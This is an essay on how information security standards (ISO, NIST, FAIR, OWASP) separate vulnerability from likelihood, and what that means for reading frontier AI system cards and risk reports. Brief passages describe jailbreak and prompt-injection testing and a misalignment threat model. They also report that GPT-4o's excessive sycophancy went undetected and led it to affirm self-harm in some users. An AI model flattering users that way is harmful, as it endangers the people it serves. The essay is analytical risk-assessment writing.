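# Vulnerability and likelihood in AI risk reports: what information security's terminology dispute shows about frontier model evaluations

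## Risk, vulnerability and likelihood, and the reports AI developers publish

In information security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and the likelihood of occurrence is the chance that harm happens in a stated period. People in the field have mixed up such terms for at least twenty years, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now publish test results that can cause the same confusion. For example, a house in a quiet village might have a lock that anyone could open with a bent hairpin, while a house with an excellent lock stands in a street where burglars try the handle every couple of months. A locksmith who inspects both can tell which lock is worse, but not which house burglars will rob first, because that also depends on how often burglars try each door.

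Suppose burglars try the village door once in a hundred years and get in nine times out of ten, while they try the city door five times a year and get in one time out of ten. They then get into the village house about once in 111 years and the city house, which has the better lock, about once every two years, or more than fifty times as often.

Each try at a door is a threat event: an attempt, accident or other occurrence that could cause harm, whether or not it does. The chance that a try succeeds is the house's susceptibility. The bad lock is the vulnerability, which raises the susceptibility but is a property of the door, not a probability. Likelihood depends on both the number of tries and the susceptibility. Severity is how bad the result would be if a burglar got in, and risk combines likelihood and severity. Suppose the village house holds a violin worth $500,000, the city house holds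 $2,000 of electronics, and a successful burglar steals all of it. If the village owner's expected loss is $4,500 a year and the city owner's is $1,000, the village house carries the larger risk, even though a burglary there is much less likely.

A vulnerability affects the likelihood of an attack, which is why the two are easy to confuse. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work for writers of internet technical documents, observes that even an easily exploited vulnerability may be tolerable if an attacker sees little to gain. He adds that if attacks are easy and well understood, and many people use the system, someone will probably be motivated enough to try. A vulnerability is therefore some evidence about likelihood. A weak lock on one cottage is poor evidence that someone will break in, but it is better evidence of a break-in somewhere when ten thousand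 houses have the same lock and many people know how to open it.

### A long quarrel over "threat"

In January 2005 SANS, a security training organisation, announced work on its yearly list of "critical internet threats", which was to contain the ten most critical vulnerabilities for Windows systems and the ten most critical for Unix and Linux. Richard Bejtlich objected to the list's title in *SANS Confuses Threats with Vulnerabilities* (2005), a post on his blog TaoSecurity. He defines a threat as a party with the capability and the intention to exploit a weakness, and he asked whether SANS meant to rank Romanian intruders ahead of Russian organised crime. In the comments he gave the example of a king who fears an attack on his castle. The king can deal with vulnerabilities by strengthening the west wall, replacing the thatched roofs and digging a well inside the walls, or he can deal with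 threats by making a truce with one neighbour, bribing another and attacking a third.

Marcus Sachs, who directed the SANS Internet Storm Center, replied under the post that the field had not agreed on a formal vocabulary and that most readers had understood the announcement. He still said he would recommend the word "vulnerability".

The information security dispute was about confusing threats with vulnerabilities, which is slightly different from confusing vulnerability with likelihood, but the two are closely related. Once "threat" means a vulnerability, no word remains for the people who might exploit it, and any estimate of likelihood has to start with those people. A list of vulnerabilities under the heading "threats" also reads like a forecast.

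Bejtlich returned to the subject in May 2005 with TaoSecurity's *Risk, Threat, and Vulnerability 101*, quoting government and Microsoft documents to show that he was not inventing definitions. One commenter thought he was being too harsh, and replied that information security was "an immature discipline that is still forming its own terminology" and that recognized experts could disagree until a consensus formed.

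The consensus formed slowly. By 2007 SANS was planning another "Internet Security Threats" report, and Bejtlich complained in TaoSecurity's *Security Language* (2007) that without settled terms "we will continue to talk past each other". Shirey noted in his glossary that year that people frequently misused "threat" to mean vulnerability. In 2011 the security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Bejtlich had accused of the same confusion, recommended a paper on the distinction between threats and vulnerabilities. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Threats vs. Vulnerabilities* (2011) told colleagues with military backgrounds to accept defeat because the words had changed meaning.

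Jack Jones, co-founder of the risk management company RiskLens, wrote that muddled terms led organisations to mislabel risks, which drew attention away from what mattered most. In the organisations he had worked with, he said, between 70% and 90% of the issues labelled "high risk" were not high risk, and about half the time they were not risks at all. He gave no data for these figures, so they are best read as a practitioner's impression.

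A widely read online encyclopedia confuses vulnerability with likelihood in its article on IT risk. The article warns that people often use "vulnerability" interchangeably with "likelihood of occurrence", which "can be problematic". But it later gives a formula in which risk depends on the value of the assets, the likelihood of the threat, the vulnerability and the impact, and it defines vulnerability there as the likelihood that someone can exploit the weakness. This likelihood rises with the attacker's potential benefit and falls with the cost of the attack. The definition is close to that of susceptibility, but the attacker's benefit mostly affects whether anyone tries, which the formula already covers under the likelihood of the threat.

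### What the developers publish

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers of these models publish safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, which serve different purposes.

A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangers a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, is built around capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. That argument is about likelihood, so a test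 of the model's ability is not enough to establish it.

A system card accompanies a particular model or release and describes how the developer tested it, what the tests found and which safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a typical example and draws on several kinds of test:

- Capability evaluations ask what the model can do. In Astra's case they include whether it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.
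- Attack tests ask whether an adversary can get past the model's defences. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI ran these on the bare model, without the extra safeguards that protect the public product. Others use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.
- Behaviour tests ask what the model tends to do. In one, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and counted how often the model's conduct raised a flag.

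A model that yields to a jailbreak resembles a bad lock, but a model that can find software flaws is more like a good set of lock picks, because the weaknesses are in other people's systems. Testing how well a model finds flaws still does not show how many attackers there are.

Risk reports are broader and newer. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and its safeguards. Under its policy, the company issues one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. It must describe the threat models (specific ways models might cause harm), the test evidence and the safeguards, then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. According to the blog post *Making sense of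 the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers three threat models: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

On its policy page, Anthropic describes its risk reports as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Readers can therefore fairly expect a risk report to give a likelihood, which they could not expect of a system card. The headline judgement may still be a word rather than a number. In August, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

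Capability assessments focus on what models can do and do not directly measure the risk they pose, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same point and adds that safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, are not meant to produce numerical estimates of likelihood either. To learn how likely a capability is to cause harm, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also testing the model's propensity, meaning how readily it behaves in a certain way in given circumstances. Propensity tests help most where the harm would start with the model. If a person would start it, estimating the likelihood also requires an estimate of how many people will try.

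### How the mistake gets made

The mistake can be one of wording, of inference or of decision, and it is worth knowing which, because the remedies differ.

Calling a weakness a likely harm, or listing it under "threats" as SANS did, is a mistake of wording. It can mislead readers even when the writer understands the matter. It is easy to correct, and Sachs did so in a single comment.

People can wrongly conclude that harm is likely because it is possible, even when they use careful vocabulary. Suppose a test shows that a model could help a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The likelihood that a novice will make one also depends on how many would try, whether they could manage the other steps, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them, all of which are still unknown. OpenAI guards against a similar mistake in the Astra card. Its tests of how the model treats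 teenagers concentrate on difficult cases, and the company cautions that the results do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in typical use.

Acting on a weakness without asking how likely anyone is to exploit it is a mistake of decision, and it is the one Jones complained of. People also do this deliberately, sometimes with good reason. *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities* (Johnston, 2010), the paper that Schneier recommended, gives the best defence of the practice. Roger Johnston, who worked on vulnerability assessment at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, accepted that vulnerabilities would be irrelevant without threats. But he argued that assessing threats is mostly speculation about people who are not present and may not exist, whereas weaknesses can be inspected. Thieves, spies and vandals can all exploit the same pickable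 lock, and many fixes cost little. An organisation that makes a reasonable effort to fix its weaknesses is therefore probably in fairly good shape whoever attacks it.

Some of Schneier's readers disagreed. One pointed out that information systems always contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, so a defender cannot ignore the attackers and just fix everything. Another thought it hopeless to defend against sophisticated attackers without studying them.

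Similar reasoning appears in AI safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the criteria by which one developer decides which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. The criteria do not include how likely anyone is to follow that pathway. This seems sound as a rule for deciding what to watch, since nobody can wait for accident statistics on a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens. It would be a much weaker basis for a drastic measure such as withholding a model from everyone. Before taking such a measure, decision-makers need some idea of the likelihood, or should at least say openly that they are acting on a weakness alone.

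The reverse mistake is to infer from the absence of harm that there is no weakness. A householder who has never been burgled may conclude that the lock is sound, when in fact no burglar has tried it. Johnston made a related objection to relying on past incidents, which leave out rare but catastrophic attacks.

A clean test of an AI model can give false comfort, as can a history without incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst conduct testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. It gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch excessive sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, in its model GPT-4o. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. OpenAI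 later made the general point too, when it revised the alignment section of the Astra card six days after publication to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

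## How ISO and NIST define vulnerability and likelihood

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary international standards, some of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes guidance for federal agencies that anyone may use. Both define vulnerability and likelihood separately, though each has also published passages that conflate the two.

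### ISO's general vocabulary

ISO 31073, ISO's *Risk management* (2022), is the broadest list of terms. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints it without changes. ISO 31073 has to serve organisations of every kind, so it defines vulnerability without mentioning computers or attackers. The definition is "intrinsic properties of something resulting in susceptibility to a risk source" that can lead to an event with consequences. A risk source is anything that could give rise to risk, alone or in combination, such as a burglar, a storm or a worn cable.

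The properties are intrinsic, so they do not depend on whether any burglars are around. ISO does not define "susceptibility", which here seems to mean only that something is open to harm, not the chance that an attempt succeeds.

ISO has separate entries for the terms that do involve chance or size:

| Term | ISO's meaning | In the burglary example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The chance of something happening, in words or numbers | "A break-in at the city house next year is fairly likely" |
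| Probability | The chance as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) | About 0.41 for at least one break-in at the city house in a year |
| Frequency | The number of events or outcomes per unit of time | Five tries and, on average, half a break-in a year at the city house |
| Exposure | How far an organisation or other interested party is subject to an event | Burglars come to the city street far more often than to the village |
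| Level of risk | The size of a risk, from its consequences and their likelihood | An expected loss of $1,000 a year in the city and $4,500 in the village |

The probability in the table is based on exactly five tries a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance of at least one break-in is about 0.41. The frequency is slightly higher, at 0.5, because it includes repeat break-ins in the same year. The two figures are almost the same for rare events but differ for common ones. If a company's staff open an infected email thirty times a year, the frequency is 30 and the probability is practically 1. ISO accepts either as a measure of likelihood.

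ISO prefers "likelihood" to "probability" partly because of translation. Some languages have no direct equivalent of "likelihood" and instead use their word for probability, with a broad meaning. English speakers often take "probability" more narrowly, as a mathematical term. ISO therefore uses "likelihood" for the broad meaning, which covers any chance, whether measured or judged.

Under this broad definition, "low" and "2% a year" are both likelihoods, but two readers may understand "low" quite differently. The definition also doesn't specify what the "something" is. It could be a try at the door, a successful entry or the loss of the violin, and each has a different chance. ISO's entry for level of risk is more helpful because it combines consequences with *their* likelihood, so the likelihood that matters for the village owner's risk is that of losing the violin.

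### Weaknesses and scenarios in information security

The guidance standard ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), applies this vocabulary to information security. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness of an asset or control" that someone can exploit so that an event with a negative consequence occurs. A control is a measure that maintains or changes risk, such as a lock, a password rule or a backup. A control can therefore have a vulnerability of its own, such as a flat battery in a burglar alarm.

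The same standard defines a threat as a potential cause of an incident that can damage a system or harm an organisation. Likelihood is again the chance of something happening, but the accompanying note refers to a frequency "over a given time period", a phrase missing from the matching note in ISO 31073.

The 2022 edition also introduced the risk scenario, a "sequence or combination of events leading from the initial cause to the unwanted consequence". This is probably the most useful addition for estimating likelihood, because it gives the "something" a beginning and an end. For example, a burglar watches the village house, waits for the owner to leave, opens the lock with a hairpin, finds the violin and gets away with it. The weak lock alone is not a scenario, since it makes one of these events easier and has little effect on the others.

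ISO/IEC does not require a scenario to name who starts it. In a separate entry, however, it classifies risk sources as human, environmental or technical, and notes that a human source may act intentionally or unintentionally.

### NIST's three steps

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) provides a procedure as well as definitions. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, security procedures, internal controls or implementation that "could be exploited by a threat source". A weakness can meet this definition even if no one ever exploits it. A threat source is either someone with the intent and means to exploit a weakness, or a situation that may accidentally exploit one. NIST sorts threat sources into adversaries, mistakes by staff, failures of equipment or software, and disasters.

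Different sources can cause the same threat event. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power cut. Each cause has its own likelihood, even though the server and its weaknesses are the same in every case.

To find the likelihood, assessors estimate how likely the threat event is to start and how likely it is to cause harm once it has started, then combine the two estimates.

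To estimate an attack's **likelihood of initiation**, assessors consider the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunities. Intent covers what the adversary wants to achieve and how much it minds discovery. Targeting is how closely it has fixed on this particular organisation. A low value for any of the three can be enough to make an attack unlikely. NIST does not expect adversaries to start an attack that they do not think will achieve their aims, to attack an organisation that they are not targeting, or to attempt something that they know is beyond their ability, though they may still attempt it if they overestimate that ability.

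NIST requires a time frame for this estimate, such as the next six months, the next year or the period until some milestone. Without one, the estimate isn't useful, since almost any attack becomes likely over a long enough period. If an event is almost certain to start within the time frame, assessors may also consider how often it will happen (the threat event frequency).

NIST's sample likelihood scale for accidents and natural events includes rates. The highest level is for events that happen more than 100 times a year, and the lowest is for those that happen less than once in ten years. The equivalent scale for attacks runs from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain" and has no rates, which is understandable because there are better records of floods than of espionage. But without rates, two assessors can agree that an attack is "highly likely" when one means a single attempt and the other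 means fifty.

The **likelihood of adverse impact** is an estimate of the chance that an event will cause harm once it has started. Every level on NIST's sample scale therefore begins with "if". The estimate depends on the vulnerabilities, the safeguards and what NIST calls predisposing conditions, which are circumstances that raise or lower that chance. It does not depend on how great the harm is. In the burglary example, it corresponds to the house's susceptibility.

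**Overall likelihood.** Assessors combine the two estimates by a rule that each organisation chooses for itself and must state openly.

The estimates are separate, but a change in one can alter the other. Adversaries may react to safeguards by waiting, choosing a less protected target, adding resources or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. For example, a better lock makes each burglary attempt less likely to succeed. It may also reduce the number of attempts, because burglars choose other houses, or lead the same burglars to return with better tools. An estimate of initiation can therefore go out of date as soon as the organisation improves its defences.

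### One flaw, two scenarios

Suppose a laboratory controls an instrument from an old computer. The program that opens data files has a publicly known flaw that lets a malicious file take over the computer and corrupt the results. The computer has no network connection, so staff bring files to it on memory sticks. The laboratory does not plan to replace the program and wants to know how likely harm is in the next twelve months.

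The vulnerability is the flaw in the program. The missing network connection is a predisposing condition, and NIST gives a stand-alone system as one example of such a condition.

In one scenario, a criminal gang emails malicious files to thousands of organisations, hoping for ransom payments. The gang has the capability and the intent, and it targets almost everybody. Its emails reach the laboratory's office computers every week, so the likelihood of initiation is very high. But the emails cannot reach the instrument, so the likelihood that they harm it is very low. NIST's sample table for combining these two likelihoods gives an overall likelihood of "low".

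In the other scenario, a technician copies a file from an infected office computer and carries it to the instrument on a memory stick. The technician means no harm, so in NIST's terms this is an accident. If the laboratory estimates from its records that an infected stick reaches the instrument about once in three years, the likelihood of occurrence is low on the scale for accidents. The old computer has nothing that checks incoming files, so an infected stick is highly likely to cause harm. The same sample table now gives "moderate". In figures, if eight in ten infected sticks cause harm, the laboratory should expect harm about once in four years.

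The flaw is the same in both scenarios, but the scenario with far fewer threat events has the higher likelihood. An assessor could not have predicted this from knowing only that the flaw was public and unrepaired. Knowing only that the computer was offline would not have been enough either, because being offline protects it from the emails but not from the sticks.

### Where the two ideas run together again

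NIST first describes likelihood of occurrence as a weighted factor based on "the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", which is a poor start because it covers only ability. The next sentence adds the chance that the event will start, and the three steps follow from there. But NIST's glossary, where a hurried reader is likely to look first, includes only the description based on ability.

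The difference can be large. An intelligence agency might be very good at getting malicious files onto offline computers, perhaps by bribing staff or leaving memory sticks in car parks. The likelihood that it exploits the laboratory's flaw is then close to 100% under the glossary definition, but very low under the three steps unless the agency has a reason to target the laboratory. A reader who treats an AI model's score on a capability evaluation as the likelihood of a catastrophe repeats the mistake in the glossary definition.

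NIST defines the severity of a weakness as the relative importance of fixing it, but allows assessors to judge severity by how much harm an exploit could do. Its sample scale, Table F-2, mixes four considerations in one score: how exposed the weakness is, how easy it is to exploit, how bad the impact could be, and how far the organisation has got with a remedy.

The laboratory's flaw is hard to place on this scale. It is not very exposed, because the computer is offline, but it is easy to exploit once a malicious file arrives. The impact might be moderate. The laboratory has no remedy in place or planned, which is part of the description of the highest level. NIST gives no rule for weighing these factors against each other, and for the middle levels it joins exposure and ease of exploitation to impact with "and/or". NIST also lets assessors begin by using the lack of a planned remedy as a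 stand-in for severity. Two competent assessors could therefore give the flaw quite different scores, and a reader who saw only the score could not tell why.

In a footnote, NIST suggests combining the adversary's capability with the severity of the vulnerability to score the likelihood of adverse impact. That likelihood should not depend on the size of the harm, but the severity score already includes it, so a vulnerability can be rated more likely to cause harm simply because the harm would be greater. The assessor then counts impact again when combining likelihood with impact to determine the risk.

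According to the same footnote, NIST's "likelihood" is a likelihood score, which assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement. The scores run from 0 to 100, so they are easy to mistake for percentage chances. On the scale for accidents, an error that happens between 10 and 100 times a year scores 80 to 95, even though it is practically certain to happen within the year.

NIST defines predisposing conditions by their effect after a threat event has started, but its examples also change the chance that the event happens, which makes them hard to assign to one estimate. A building in a hurricane region is more likely to meet a hurricane, and an offline computer is less likely to meet a network attack. In the laboratory's case, an assessor could reasonably say either that no network attack on the instrument can start or that attacks start constantly and always fail, as long as the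 missing connection counts only once. If it lowers both the likelihood that an attack starts and the likelihood that it succeeds, the overall likelihood in the email scenario falls from "low" to "very low" without any new evidence.

NIST accepts that estimates of likelihood can be very uncertain when attackers are skilled and persistent. In such cases, it lets organisations assume the worst, that the event is certain to happen in the foreseeable future, or assume that the event is unlikely because nobody has observed it. Either assumption may be defensible as a policy when there is no evidence, and NIST requires organisations to state their assumptions. The danger is that a report will put the "high" or "low" rating in its summary and leave the assumption behind it in an appendix.

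ISO's entry for "threat" also mixes in likelihood. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the entry defines a threat as a potential source of danger, harm or some other undesirable outcome, which makes no claim about likelihood. But the first note to the entry describes a threat as "a negative situation in which loss is likely". Under that note, putting an item on a list of threats implies that loss is likely before anyone has estimated the likelihood. ISO may have chosen this wording for symmetry, since it treats risk as including welcome outcomes and describes an opportunity, in almost the same words, as a situation in which gain is likely. The definition in ISO/IEC 27005 is safer for information security because it describes a threat only as a potential cause.

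### Revisions up to late 2026

Neither body appears to have replaced these definitions. NIST lists no version of its guide later than September 2012. That version replaced *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002), which described risk as the net negative impact of "the exercise of a vulnerability", considering both probability and impact. The 2002 guide paired vulnerabilities with threats in a table. In 2012 NIST warned against strict one-to-one pairing, because there can be too many threats and vulnerabilities, and one event may exploit several vulnerabilities. It recommended using scenarios to avoid this problem.

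ISO's texts are closer to revision. ISO 31073 is still in its first edition, but a standards catalogue lists a preliminary ISO project to revise it. ISO/IEC took the first step towards a new version of ISO/IEC 27005 on 9 July 2026, when it registered a proposal, and the 2022 edition remains in force. ISO has also circulated a committee draft of a new ISO 31000, the general risk standard from which ISO/IEC 27005 takes its definition of likelihood.

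The largest change so far is to ISO/IEC 27000, which used to hold the shared vocabulary for the whole family of information security standards. In July 2026 a new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), turned it into an overview and states that it is "no longer a terminology document". IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a notice on a website for users of these standards, counts 65 definitions removed and 12 left, and complains that the new edition costs about six Swiss francs a page when the old one was free. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft of the new edition kept an entry for likelihood but had none for vulnerability or threat.

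This has little effect on the definitions themselves, since ISO/IEC 27005 has its own entries for all three words. But the field no longer has a common dictionary, so readers must look up each term in the separate standards that use it.

### Remedies that carry over

The ISO and NIST texts contain five remedies that would work equally well in other kinds of risk assessment, including those of AI developers:

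- **Separate entries for vulnerability and likelihood.** With a word for each, an assessor can report a serious weakness and admit in the same sentence that nobody knows how likely anyone is to exploit it.
- **A named scenario.** If the assessor writes out every event from the initial cause to the harm, readers can check which of them the evidence covers. A test of the laboratory's program would cover the effect of a malicious file, and would leave out how the file gets there.
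- **A named threat source.** The gang and the technician threaten the same computer at very different rates. A likelihood for "attackers" or "misuse" in general hides such differences.
- **A time frame.** The laboratory can wait for next year's budget if it expects harm once in four years, but not if it expects harm next month.
- **A conditional estimate kept apart from an unconditional one.** The chance of harm if someone tries and the chance that someone tries in the first place need different evidence. Testers can often measure the conditional chance by making the attempts themselves, but their attempts cannot show how many other people will make one.

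## Vulnerability defined as a probability

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating how often an organisation will suffer a particular kind of loss and how large the losses will be. Jack Jones, who complained about mislabelled "high" risks, created it in the early 2000s, according to Tucker's *Expanding the FAIR Vision*. ISO and NIST treat a vulnerability as a weakness, but for most of its history FAIR defined vulnerability as the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. In this sense, the village house, where nine in ten burglary attempts succeed, has a vulnerability of 90%.

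Steve Poppe defends the definition in *What Is Vulnerability?*, a post for the FAIR Institute, which develops and teaches the method. He observes that in everyday English vulnerability is a condition, as when Little Red Riding Hood is vulnerable to the wolf. Security writers also use the word for whatever puts an asset in that condition, such as a flaw in a program, and leave readers to work out which sense they mean. FAIR defines vulnerability as the degree of the condition, so an analyst can use it in calculations that aren't possible with a flaw, such as multiplying it by a number of attacks.

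One of Poppe's examples shows how hard it is to estimate this probability without letting attackers' interest affect it. A company enforces only moderately strong passwords, but capable attackers do not want what the passwords protect. Poppe concludes that the vulnerability may be low. He is right if a few unskilled attackers try and mostly fail. But if nobody tries, the example shows only that threat events are few, and most people who did attack the passwords might still succeed.

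### How the factors fit together

FAIR's formula for the frequency of harm is:

**Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability**

The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technology standards, maintains a version of the method called Open FAIR. It explains the two kinds of event using the example of a technician who trips over a power cord. The trip is a threat event, and it becomes a loss event only if the plug comes out.

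Each factor on the right of the formula depends on two others. Suppose 50 burglars a year walk past the city house and one in ten of them tries the door:

| Factor | Meaning | City house |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often a possible attacker or other source of harm reaches the asset | 50 burglars a year |
| Probability of action | The chance that contact leads to an attempt | 10% |
| **Threat event frequency** | Contact frequency × probability of action | 5 tries a year |
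| Threat capability | The skill and resources of those who try, ranked against all attackers | An even mix, from the least to the most skilled |
| Resistance strength | The share of all attackers that the defences can stop | 90% |
| **Vulnerability** | The chance that capability exceeds resistance | 10% |
| **Loss event frequency** | Threat event frequency × vulnerability | 0.5 break-ins a year |

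A tornado that reaches a house always acts on it, so its probability of action is 100%. But people may decide not to act, and The Open Group lists three influences on that decision: the value they expect to gain, the effort they expect to make and the risk of getting caught.

Vulnerability depends on the attackers' capability as well as on the lock. If only the more skilled half of burglars work in the city street, the same lock stops 80% of them instead of 90%, so the vulnerability doubles from 10% to 20%. Vulnerability also depends on the kind of attack. The Open Group compares a security control to a rope, whose strength rating is useful if someone hangs a weight on it but not if someone sets it on fire.

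An analyst can estimate vulnerability by counting how many past attempts succeeded, or by comparing the attackers' capability with the strength of the defences. Counting is better if there have been enough attempts. The comparison depends more on judgement, because attackers' capability has no natural unit. Analysts do not have to estimate every factor, and can start from threat event frequency if they have good records of attacks.

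The table has no separate row for a weakness in the ISO and NIST sense. A bad lock appears as low resistance strength. If burglars can see it from the street, it also raises the probability of action, because the job looks easy. The same weakness can therefore affect both numbers that the analyst multiplies.

### Laptops and insiders

Poppe applies the formula to two ways confidential information might leak. Staff lose ten laptops a year, and 1% of these losses expose the information. An insider abuses privileged access once every ten years, and 25% of such abuses expose the information. For the insider, 0.1 × 25% gives 0.025 leaks a year, or one every 40 years.

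Poppe's table wrongly gives one leak a year for the laptops. The correct figure is 0.1 a year (10 × 1%), or one leak every ten years. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* repeats the table with the same mistake.

The error could change a decision. In the printed table, laptop leaks are 40 times as frequent as insider leaks, so an insider leak would have to cost more than 40 times as much to be the larger risk. With the correct figure, it would only have to cost more than four times as much, which is quite plausible because an insider may know what to steal. Readers can find the mistake because Poppe printed both inputs, which they could not have done if he had only rated the laptops "high" and the insider "low".

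### Harm that is likelier than the attack

FAIR's supporters object to the last of NIST's three steps, in which assessors combine the likelihood that a threat event starts and the likelihood that it then causes harm. NIST says assessors may use the higher of the two values, the lower, either one alone or a weighted average, or define their own rule. Poppe replies that the only correct rule is to multiply the two values, which NIST does not mention.

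Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of starting and a 20% chance of causing harm if it does. The chance of harm is then 6%. Taking the lower value gives 20%, averaging the two gives 25% and taking the higher value gives 30%, so these rules overstate the likelihood by a factor of between three and five. Using one value alone is easier to defend, because NIST attaches an assumption to it. An assessor who uses only the 30% assumes that every attack causes harm, in effect multiplying by 100%. That is a legitimate worst case if the report states the assumption.

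A more serious fault is that NIST's sample table for this step, Table G-5, can rate harm from an attack as likelier than the attack itself. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates this with a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic until it stops working. The likelihood of an attack is "moderate". The site is old and would almost certainly fail, so the likelihood of harm given an attack is "very high". The table combines these into an overall likelihood of "high".

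NIST gives each rating a range on a scale from 0 to 100. If these are percentages, "moderate" is 21% to 79% and "very high" is 96% to 100%. Multiplying the lowest values of these two ranges gives about 20%, and multiplying the highest gives 79%. The product is therefore "moderate" in almost every case and never reaches 80%, where "high" begins.

The FAIR Institute proposed a replacement table, for which it multiplied the ranges in this way and took the midpoint of each result. The same method gives these ratings:

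| Attack starts | Harm if it starts | NIST's overall rating | Product of the ranges | Rating at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Very high | High | 20–79% | Moderate |
| Very low | Very high | Low | 0–4% | Very low |
| Low | High | Moderate | 4–19% | Low |
| High | High | High | 64–90% | Moderate |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | 0–3% | Very low |

The laboratory with the infected memory sticks is an example of the third row. The table gives an overall likelihood of "moderate", which means one to ten times a year on NIST's scale for accidents. But the laboratory should expect harm only about once in four years, so the rating should have stayed "low".

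In 14 of the table's 25 cells, the overall rating is higher than one of its two input ratings. In seven of these cells, it is higher than the likelihood that the threat event happens, which is impossible if the rating words mean the same thing throughout. In the other seven, it is higher than the likelihood that a single event causes harm, which can be correct if there are many events. At the city house, the chance of a break-in is 10% for each try but 41% for the year. NIST's table correctly rates this case "moderate", whereas the FAIR Institute's replacement would rate it "low". FAIR's own formula avoids the problem because it uses the number of attacks rather than the chance of at least one.

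### Scores or probabilities?

NIST could defend its table by pointing to its footnote, which describes the likelihoods as scores. If they are only scores, "high" may mean one thing for an attack and another for the overall result, and the table only ranks threats. The FAIR Institute anticipated this defence and asked why NIST used a scale from 0 to 100 if it did not mean percentages, and how anyone could explain to a manager that the words had changed meaning between tables. These are fair questions, especially since NIST calls the result "overall likelihood".

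The FAIR Institute's *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30* responds to Richard Goyette, a reader who defended NIST in the comments. Goyette described a case in which an assessor must consider the attackers' abilities, the strength of a signal they might intercept and any shielding around the equipment. He argued that a method based only on likelihood in the strict sense would get such a case wrong, and that an experienced assessor would use "gut feel" to choose a rating.

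The FAIR Institute answered that experts can express the same judgement as a range of numbers. For the denial-of-service attack, they would begin with an absurdly wide range, from one attack in a million years to a million attacks a year. They would narrow it until they were 90% confident that it contained the true figure, then do the same for the chance that an attack causes an outage. A computer would repeatedly draw a value from each range and combine the two, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result might be a very wide range, but outages would never be more frequent than attacks.

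This answers the objection that numbers require a long history of incidents. It does not show that the experts' ranges are accurate, which is hard to check for a kind of attack the organisation has never suffered. But unlike the word "moderate", a wide range at least shows managers how little anyone knows.

The FAIR Institute also complained that NIST's ratings have no time frame, so "high" might refer to this week or to a lifetime. NIST does require a time frame, so the complaint is only partly fair, but a manager can easily receive the rating without it.

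### How an average hides an unlikely attack

The *Risk Rating Methodology* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, uses averages throughout. A tester scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and takes the mean as the likelihood. Four factors describe the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and numbers. The other four describe how easy the weakness is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is and how likely an attack is to escape detection. A mean below 3 is "Low", a mean from 3 to just under 6 is "Medium", and a mean of 6 or more is "High".

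Suppose everyone knows about a flaw, automated tools can find and exploit it, and nothing records the attack. In OWASP's method, all four factors for the weakness then score 9. Suppose also that the only possible attackers are a small group with no technical skills and little or nothing to gain, who would need full access or expensive resources. The four factors for the attackers then get their lowest available scores, which are 1 for skill, 1 for motive, 0 for opportunity and 2 for numbers. The eight scores average 5, so the likelihood is "Medium". If the impact would be high, the overall severity is "High".

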